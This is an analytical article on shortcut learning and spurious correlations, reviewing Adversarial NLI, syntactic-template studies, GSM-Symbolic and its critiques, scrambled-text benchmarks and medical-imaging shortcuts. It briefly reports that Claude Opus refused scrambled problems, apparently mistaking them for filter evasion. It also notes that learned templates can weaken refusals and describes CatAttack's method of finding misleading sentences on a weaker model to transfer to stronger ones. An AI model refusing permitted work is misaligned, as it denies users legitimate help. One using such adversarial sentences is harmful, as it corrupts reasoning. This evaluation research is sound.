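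### Sentences written until the model fails

*Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Nie, Williams and colleagues, collected examples written to fool a model, an approach Gardner and colleagues avoided. The researchers showed crowd workers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis with that label that the model would get wrong. After each attempt, the workers saw the model's answer and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. They earned a bonus if they fooled the model and other people confirmed the label. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the new examples after each one.

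In one example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model answered that the passage implies this. The model may have relied on words shared by the passage and the sentence. But a model can fail many of the items without relying on a spurious feature. When an expert labelled 500 items from each round, 58% on average required reasoning from outside knowledge or additional facts, and 27% involved numbers.

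The table gives scores for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The attacks targeted BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the other two.

| RoBERTa trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| All the data, including the new examples | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| All the data, but with hypotheses only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
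| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

BERT scores 0% on the first round's test by construction because it was used to select the items, as with the model used to select ImageNet-A. Similarly, the scores in the first row are below guessing because the workers wrote those items to fool other versions of RoBERTa. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often the models fail. In the last two rounds, workers who were trying to cause mistakes produced a confirmed one in only 8% to 9% of their attempts.

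Judging by the third row, the new data seem to contain cues of their own. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa did only about two points better with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the test is difficult, but a model that never saw the passage still scored 9 to 16 points above guessing. They acknowledge that people's hypotheses still contain some patterns, such as more negation in contradictions. The cues from the older collections did stop working, since a model trained only on the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI scored 29% to 33% on the new tests, no better than guessing.

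All of these scores, from the tests with distracting sentences to Adversarial NLI, come from models available by 2020, so they do not show how well the language models of 2025 and 2026 would do on the same tests. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the tests have been public for years and may be in its training data.

### Grammatical patterns tied to a subject

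More recent evidence concerns a subtler cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, investigated whether language models link a sentence's grammatical pattern to a subject area and then answer from the pattern. By a pattern, or syntactic template, they mean a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. They compared several ways of rewording such a question:

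- Synonyms keep the pattern and the meaning ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?").
- Antonyms keep the pattern but spoil the meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?").
- Random words keep only the pattern and the name ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?").
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the pattern ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?").

A model that answers "France" to the nonsense versions may be responding to the pattern, or it may associate Paris with France whatever the question is. To tell which, Shaib and colleagues compared patterns from the right subject with patterns from another subject. If the model has only memorised the pair of names, changing the pattern should not change its answer.

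The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The pattern for countries was "[name] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]", which is deliberately vague so that it gives no hint of geography. The researchers then tested the models by putting a place and its country into the pattern for another kind of fact, such as the genre of a film or book.

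In this table, the first figure is accuracy with a pattern from the right subject, and the second is accuracy with one from another subject. The columns give model size in billions of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
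| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

Changing to another subject's pattern lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points with the training wording, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. Part of this loss could occur because a familiar fact appears in an unfamiliar sentence. The paraphrases roughly measure this effect, since they have a new pattern that training did not link to another subject. For the largest model, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 10 points, whereas using another subject's pattern lowered it by 54. For the smallest, the losses were 40 and 51 points, so unfamiliarity could explain most of its drop.

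The models probably need some familiar words as well as the grammatical pattern to give the right answer. When the prompts used random words, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the models answered only 13% to 24% correctly in the familiar pattern and did slightly better in the unfamiliar one. Prompts with antonyms worked better, and they stay closer to ordinary sentences ("Where is Paris undefined?" keeps "where is"). The training data also limits the conclusion because it always paired each pattern with one kind of fact, which ordinary text does not do.

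### The test on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions that combines many examples with a fixed set of templates. They could not know which patterns a model associated with a task, so they tried them all. If the model answered an example correctly with a template, they counted that template as familiar for the example. Otherwise, they counted it as foreign. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms and compared the results.

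| Model | Sentiment of tweets, familiar / foreign | Sentence pairs, familiar / foreign |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% / 48% | 61% / 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 44% | 53% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 36% | 44% / 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% / 33% | 84% / 81% |

Three of the four models did much worse with the foreign templates. But the method would produce a gap even if no model linked patterns to subjects, because the familiar templates are by definition the ones the model had just succeeded with. If some templates are clearer than others, they will mostly end up in the familiar group, and they will still be clearer after a few words are replaced with synonyms. CounterAnimal's easy and hard backgrounds have the same weakness.

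The results with other wordings do not show whether the models rely on grammatical patterns or on particular words. According to Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on grammatical patterns should also do well when a familiar template contains antonyms or random words. On the tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words. On the sentence pairs, GPT-4o scored 89% with random words in the instruction and 44% with synonyms, which neither explanation predicts.

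OLMo-2-7B is also the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also found that links between pattern and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Their fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that language models can learn such links, but it is much less clear how often models in use depend on them.

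### Confident guesses from a surname

A spurious correlation can also make a language model's errors harder to detect. Many methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, look for signs that the model is uncertain. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether these methods still work when a spurious correlation makes the model confident.

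They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and linked surnames to attributes. With probability $\rho$, the surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was a random choice from all $k$ possible values. Someone who knows only the surname can therefore guess correctly with probability

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0 and there are 100 possible cities, the surname doesn't help in guessing the city, and a guess is right 1% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right about 90% of the time.

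Wang and colleagues trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and kept others back to test the detection methods. Some of the methods measure how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. Another uses a simple classifier to look for signs of a false answer in the model's internal activity. Several worked well when surnames were uninformative, but all became less accurate as $\rho$ rose, and at 0.9 most were no longer reasonably reliable.

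This is probably because a guess from a strong cue resembles a memory. If nine in ten people with a certain surname come from one city, high confidence in that city is mostly justified, but it doesn't show which people come from elsewhere. The error is similar to an image classifier's failure to recognize a cow on sand, except that a reader who doesn't know the person can't see the mistake.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the link with surnames became stronger, the models gave this answer less often and became less accurate about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

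In real training data, nobody sets $\rho$, so the researchers needed a substitute. They asked existing models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. If $A$ is the set of articles that mention the names in the question, and $B$ the set that mention those in the answer, the measure is

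$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Wang and colleagues report that as $J$ rose, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently, even when the answers were wrong. On two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they also tested detection methods that need access to a model's internals. Most of these methods did barely better than guessing in the group of questions with the highest $J$.

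These results are less conclusive than those with invented people, because $J$ measures more than misleading links. Two names often appear in the same articles because they belong together, as a scientist and her university do. Questions with a high $J$ may also differ in other ways, such as having wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Only the experiment with surnames changed the strength of the correlation and kept everything else the same.

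## Arithmetic word problems with changed names, numbers and added sentences

One formula solves an arithmetic problem for any names and numbers, so researchers can produce many versions of the problem and know the answer to each. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only the four basic operations. GSM8K is so popular that some of its test problems may have ended up in the training data of models tested on it.

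The researchers picked 100 of the test problems at random and turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers. Each slot has a list or range of allowed values, and extra conditions keep the problem sensible, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems, or 50 sets of 100. They read ten problems from each template and re-examined any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

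In one of the problems, someone picks $x$ pieces of fruit on Friday, $y$ on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so the total is $x+y+2x$. The first and third rows of this table are shortened versions of a problem from the paper, and the middle row is made up.

| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number. How many does he have? | 190 |
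| New name and numbers | Maya picks 31 plums on Friday and 47 on Saturday. On Sunday she picks twice Friday's number. How many does she have? | 140 |
| Irrelevant clause added | As in the first row, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. | 190 |

Changing the numbers in the problem changes the answer, so a model that has memorised "190" gets the new version wrong. Changing the name does not affect the answer, and neither does adding the remark that five of the kiwis are small, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted those five and answered 185.

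Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar remarks in training problems that did call for subtraction. If so, the wording of the clause is a spurious feature, much like the shared words in reading tests with distracting sentences. The researchers also found that models often interpreted "discount" as multiplication, whatever the context.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that adding irrelevant text to these problems can lower accuracy. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, that paper focused on prompting techniques.

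### How much accuracy the models lost

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model saw eight solved examples before every problem and wrote out its reasoning. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
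| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names left accuracy close to that on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered it more, and the added clause lowered it far more than either. The paper reports a drop of up to 65%. This figure is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% with the added clause.

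Some other rows of the results appear to contain copying errors. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores, to the decimal, on four of the five rewritten sets, although their scores on the original problems differ by 13 points.

The extra length of the problems does not explain the drop in accuracy. In another set, the researchers added a clause that affected the answer, such as a further price reduction in a problem about the cost of a phone call. GPT-4o scored 93.9% on this set and Gemma 2 9B scored 68.1%, even though these problems usually require more calculation than those with an irrelevant clause.

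Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that these models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. Critics have offered other explanations for the drop in accuracy, including sampling error, larger numbers, memorised test problems and clauses that a sensible reader might take into account.

### What chance can explain

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, the standard error of its score is

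$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. A second run on 100 different problems has the same error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A 2-point drop therefore says very little.

Pairing the problems reduces the standard error, because only problems with different results in the two versions contribute to it. Suppose 4 of 100 problems go from right to wrong after a change, and 2 go from wrong to right. The drop is again 2 points, but its standard error is now $\sqrt{4+2}/100$, or 2.4 points. With 5,000 pairs in the same proportions, it would be only 0.35 points if all the pairs were independent. But fifty versions of one template are not fully independent, so the actual standard error is between 0.35 and 2.4 points. It would be 2.4 points if all fifty pairs from each template had the same result, because the 5,000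 pairs would then provide no more information than 100.

GSM-Symbolic compares 50 new versions of each problem with a single original, so adding more versions cannot make the score on the originals more precise. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the originals and averaged 80.7% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this drop as if the 85.0% were exact. The 50 scores on new versions have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the drop is ten times that. But the 85.0% comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the drop is only 1.2 standard errors.

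*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) made this objection and proposed a test that allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with the test's assumptions but accept that their results are not statistically significant under them.

In the full results, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. This is weaker evidence against chance than it may seem, because all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their new versions, nearly every model would show a drop, and the 25 results would provide little more evidence than a single result.

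Chance also accounts for much of what the paper calls "noticeable variance". Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. Its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the best of 50 such scores is normally about 4.5 standard deviations, or 13 points, above the worst. If a coin weighted to the model's average accuracy had decided whether each answer was right, the standard deviation would have been larger, at 4.1 points.

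Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a coin is the wrong comparison, because anyone who understands a problem should solve every version of it. Their own figures allow an estimate of how far the models fall short of this. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model solves a random version of template $i$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of its scores on sets of 100. If results on different templates are independent, the chance that two versions of the same template get different results is, on average,

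$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}2p_i(1-p_i)=200\,s^2.$$

The inconsistency comes to 18% for Gemma 2 9B and 7% for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues seem to be right on this point, since 18% is a lot for school arithmetic. But these figures don't identify the cause, and calculation errors would raise them too.

None of these statistical objections affects the main result for the added clause. Adding the clause lowered accuracy by 15 to 63 points for the seven models in the table, compared with the same templates without it.

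### Larger numbers, memorised problems and code

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. They described the chance of a right answer by

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 V+u_i,$$

where $V$ is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and $u_i$ is the difficulty of template $i$. They then resampled the templates 2,000 times to see how much $\beta_1$ varied. It was significant for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so some of the models probably do find the new versions harder.

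The new versions also contain larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, so each extra digit adds about one. When they included this measure in the equation, half of the remaining significant effects disappeared.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged widening the ranges slightly to get enough versions of each problem. They argued that this hardly mattered, because Gemma 2 9B got 98.3% of its written calculations right on the new versions, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But the difference grows over a whole solution. In a problem with four calculations, those rates give at least one error 6.6% of the time instead of 4.3%. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain roughly 2 of the 8 points that Gemma 2 9B lost.

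A model that had memorised the original problems would do better on them than on new versions with equally large numbers. The effects that remained after adjusting for number size are consistent with memorisation but do not prove it, since the originals could be easier in some other way. The results for changed names and numbers also do not show whether a model memorised the problems. A model that recognises a problem under new names can still give the memorised answer. New numbers make that answer wrong, but they may also make the arithmetic harder.

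Having a computer do the arithmetic should separate the two explanations. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight affected models to write a short Python program for each problem, then ran the programs. Only Phi-3.5-mini still showed a significant effect with either of the two prompts they tried, and its p-value was just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

This is not strong evidence that arithmetic was the problem, because two prompts that only reworded the solved examples in plain language worked nearly as well. With those, six of the eight models no longer showed a significant effect. Długosz and colleagues had also selected these eight because they showed an effect in the first test, so some of them would probably have lost it in any second test. Code also does not remove every difficulty with large numbers. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers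 often caused errors in reasoning as well as calculation.

### Whether the added clause is really irrelevant

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models make a reasonable guess when they treat an irrelevant clause as relevant. A person who reads that five kiwis were small may also guess that the small ones don't count, since the question mentions them. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models had in the original paper.

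GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117 of 945. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample is too small to rule out a real drop of a few points, but large enough to rule out a drop of 30.

The result depends heavily on the filter. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the clauses, while a second judge, Claude Opus, accepted 36%, and the two often disagreed about individual clauses. One rejected clause was that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season. Most people would probably ignore last season's weight when the question gives the current one. A language model used as a judge may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the clause misleads other models. The filter would then remove the most misleading clauses, the reverse of adversarial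 filtering, and make models look better than they are. Judgements from people would help, but neither the post nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report how well people do on these problems.

Some of the original errors are also hard to defend as reasonable guesses. In one problem, the task is to find what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and an extra detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, although the prices in the question add up to $291.

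Mirzadeh and colleagues also replaced the usual eight solved examples with eight other problems that contained irrelevant clauses, and every solution ignored the clause. If a model was merely unsure whether the questioner wanted it to use such clauses, these examples should have shown it that they don't matter. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples than with the usual ones, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against ambiguity as the explanation for those two small models, but it is weak evidence about a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which may learn much more from examples.

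The size of the drop also depends on who writes the clauses. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) built their own set, using one clause per template, proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 and selected by a person. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell 30 points on this set, compared with 57 in the original test, though the prompts also differed.

Their test includes a control that the original lacked. For every misleading clause, they wrote a neutral clause of the same length with the same number, and another neutral clause without a number.

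| Added to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral clause without a number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral clause with a number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Misleading clause with the same number | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Of the 17 points that Llama lost, about 1 came from the extra words, about 4 from the presence of a number, and the other 12 from the meaning of the clause. The same number lowered accuracy much less in a neutral sentence, so models evidently do not just use every number in a problem.

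### Where the clause takes effect inside a model

Qu and Gomes also looked for where the misleading clause disrupts a model's internal processing. Llama 3.3 70B processes text in 80 successive layers, and they divide its work on a word problem into four stages. In the kiwi problem, the model would first reduce the story to two quantities and a doubling. By about layer 36 it would have the formula $x+y+2x$. It would substitute 44 and 58 around layer 40 and calculate the result in the remaining layers.

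To find the stage that fails, they took problems that Llama solved with the neutral clause but got wrong with the misleading one. They ran both versions and, at a chosen layer, copied the model's internal representation of the neutral version into the run with the misleading version. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the share of the damage repaired is

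$$\rho=\frac{\ell_{\text{after copying}}-\ell_{\text{misleading}}}{\ell_{\text{neutral}}-\ell_{\text{misleading}}}.$$

Copying at any layer up to 22 repaired all of the damage, but copying at layer 36 repaired only a tenth of it, because by then the model had already taken the information it uses from the question. The damage therefore occurs between those layers, where Qu and Gomes had located planning in separate experiments on problems without misleading clauses.

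Qu and Gomes then examined these layers' attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. Among the heads that took information from the misleading clause, they found 163 that made the model more likely to use the clause and 134 that made it less likely to. Doubling the output of those 134 heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers.

That figure needs a comparison because the test used only problems the model had got wrong, so almost any change to the model could only help. Doubling a similar number of random heads from other layers corrected 19%. Doubling the 163 heads that pushed towards the clause corrected 33%, which counts against the idea that they cause the errors. Qu and Gomes explain that their measure covers only a head's direct response to the clause, while doubling affects everything the head does.

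The heads matter for solving problems of this kind. When the researchers switched off both groups, Llama solved 2% of the problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when they switched off as many random heads. Two people who did not know which heads were off classified 60 errors from each condition. They agreed that the model had planned the wrong operations in 91% of the errors with the selected heads off, and in 10% with random heads off.

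In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the damage also began during planning, but doubling the heads helped less, and the most important group of heads differed between models. The evidence that the damage begins during planning is therefore stronger than the evidence for what each group of heads does.

Finding the stage where the error occurs does not show whether the models are matching patterns or making a reasonable guess about what the question means. A model that subtracts the small kiwis out of habit and one that subtracts them because it concludes they shouldn't count both have the wrong plan, and both errors would appear in the same layers.

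### Sentences chosen because they cause errors

Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for errors when the added sentence is unrelated to the problem. *CatAttack* (2025) searched for unrelated sentences that caused errors in a weaker model, then added them to mathematics problems for reasoning models, which made more errors as a result.

The weaker model and the stronger ones must therefore share some weakness, as DenseNet-121 did with the networks used to select the photographs for ImageNet-A. An attacker could use the weaker model to search for sentences that also mislead the stronger ones. But because the added sentences were chosen to cause errors, the error rate doesn't show how often ordinary irrelevant sentences would do so.

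If a tester counts a problem as failed when the model errs with any one of three added sentences, the baseline should also give the model three attempts at the problem without an added sentence. A model that errs at random on 2% of attempts will get about 5.9% of problems wrong at least once in three attempts, even if the added sentences have no effect.

### Contest problems in scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed how problems look but kept their names, numbers and answers. They used harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. A program rewrote each problem in 13 ways. Some are mild, such as putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two problems, or write the text up and down the columns of a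 grid. The prompt explained how to undo every change except "not not".

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, losing 3% and 8% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them. Open models lost much more through actual failures, averaging drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Nemotron. All the models handled "not not" and replacement words defined in the prompt fairly well. The open models all did worse on the group of changes that reversed the order of sentences, words or letters, and on those that arranged the text in a grid.

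Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning depends too much on ordinary formatting. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models could not unscramble the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the 34-point difference must come from reading the grid. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes isolated letters hard for them to reassemble. Long attempts at unscrambling could also use up the 32,000 chunks allowed for each answer, and the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong.

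To avoid this difficulty, they also gave the models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last one. All five open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it followed others than when it appeared alone. The commercial models were less affected, though the researchers tested them only with four problems at a time. Like the small kiwis, the earlier problems are irrelevant to the last one, but the models had to solve them first, so their own long working may have distracted them more than the questions did.

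In three of the open models, the middle and later layers directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model was solving the last one. Golikov and colleagues believe this causes the errors, but they only measured the attention. Their evidence for a cause is therefore weaker than that of Qu and Gomes, who altered the attention heads and saw the answers change.

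## Medical images and questions that differ from the training data

The pneumonia model mentioned at the start, which had learned to identify the hospital, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays as an outside test.

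They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
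| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the two. Yet within each hospital, it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's X-rays. The high score must therefore come from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

If a cue is either present or absent, its AUC has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia X-rays that have the cue and $b$ the share of other X-rays that have it. Then, counting ties as half,

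$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. A rule that uses only the hospital should therefore score about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. If every X-ray with pneumonia is paired with every X-ray without it, almost three quarters of the pairs have a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. The scores within each hospital imply that the model ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, which can be done from the hospital alone.

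False alarms show the effect on patients more clearly. When Zech and colleagues set the model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test set. The rate was 77% in Indiana, and also 77% for NIH patients tested separately, even though the model had trained on NIH X-rays. A hospital that bought the model because of the 29% figure could have had many more false alarms than it expected.

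### Whether the hospital cue does harm elsewhere

All the Indiana X-rays came from one system, so the hospital cue could no longer help the model trained on both hospitals. That model still scored higher there than the other two. Its drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the cue misled it in Indiana. With only 39 pneumonia cases there, its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

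Zech and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the cue. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how these cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
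| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on equal rates did almost equally well inside and outside its training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the models did at their training hospitals, but all four models trained on unequal rates did worse in Indiana than the one trained on equal rates. This suggests that learning the hospital cue made the models worse at detecting pneumonia itself. The evidence is fairly weak, since all five Indiana scores depend on the same 39 cases and the margins of error overlap.

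Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians use to mark left or right was one clue, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or file compression may explain this.

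Similar cues exist within a single hospital. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours. An ordinary test set from Mount Sinai would contain the same difference.

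*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, a later study, covers 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, chest sounds and discharge summaries. Ordinary testing overestimated accuracy by 20% on average compared with testing on outside data. The paper attributes this to shortcuts created by how the data were acquired. For example, doctors who suspect a certain lung disease may order a special scan, and a model can then recognise the type of scan instead of the disease. Differences between the hospitals' patients or labels could also explain part of the gap.

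Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube. Such a model might score well at any hospital that uses chest tubes, but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need a diagnosis.

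### Mutations that tend to occur together

Cancer pathology has a similar problem, in which the misleading cue is part of the patient's disease. Some treatments depend on biomarkers, such as a mutation in a gene. Laboratories detect these biomarkers with molecular tests, but researchers have trained models to predict them from microscope images of the tumour, which would be faster and cheaper than the tests.

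In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues tested leading AI methods for predicting biomarkers on more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models often achieved high accuracy by relying on features that accompany the biomarker. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can learn to predict a BRAF mutation from signs of MSI without detecting any effect of the mutation itself.

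A hypothetical example shows how well a model could predict BRAF mutations from MSI alone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 100 of these and 50 of the other 800 have a BRAF mutation. The model recognises MSI perfectly but has no other information about BRAF. Two thirds of the tumours with the mutation have MSI, compared with 12% of those without it, so the formula for a single cue gives an AUC of 0.77. But among tumours with MSI, the model gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

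If this model predicts a BRAF mutation whenever it detects MSI, it classifies 850 of the 1,000 tumours correctly, the same number as if it never predicted a mutation. It wrongly predicts a mutation in 100 tumours and misses 50 real mutations, which could lead to the wrong treatment.

The Warwick team checked for this by testing the models within subgroups, such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers. The University of Warwick reports that accuracy fell substantially, but its statement includes no subgroup figures. Any model would lose accuracy without a helpful cue, so only a fall to the level of guessing would show that the model had learned nothing specific to BRAF.

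The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. For certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored around 75%. If guessing would score 50%, grade alone achieves about five sixths of the models' advantage over guessing. Grade is visible on the slide, so a model could gain most of that advantage by estimating it. The comparison shows that the models added little to what pathologists already record, though it doesn't prove that they relied on grade.

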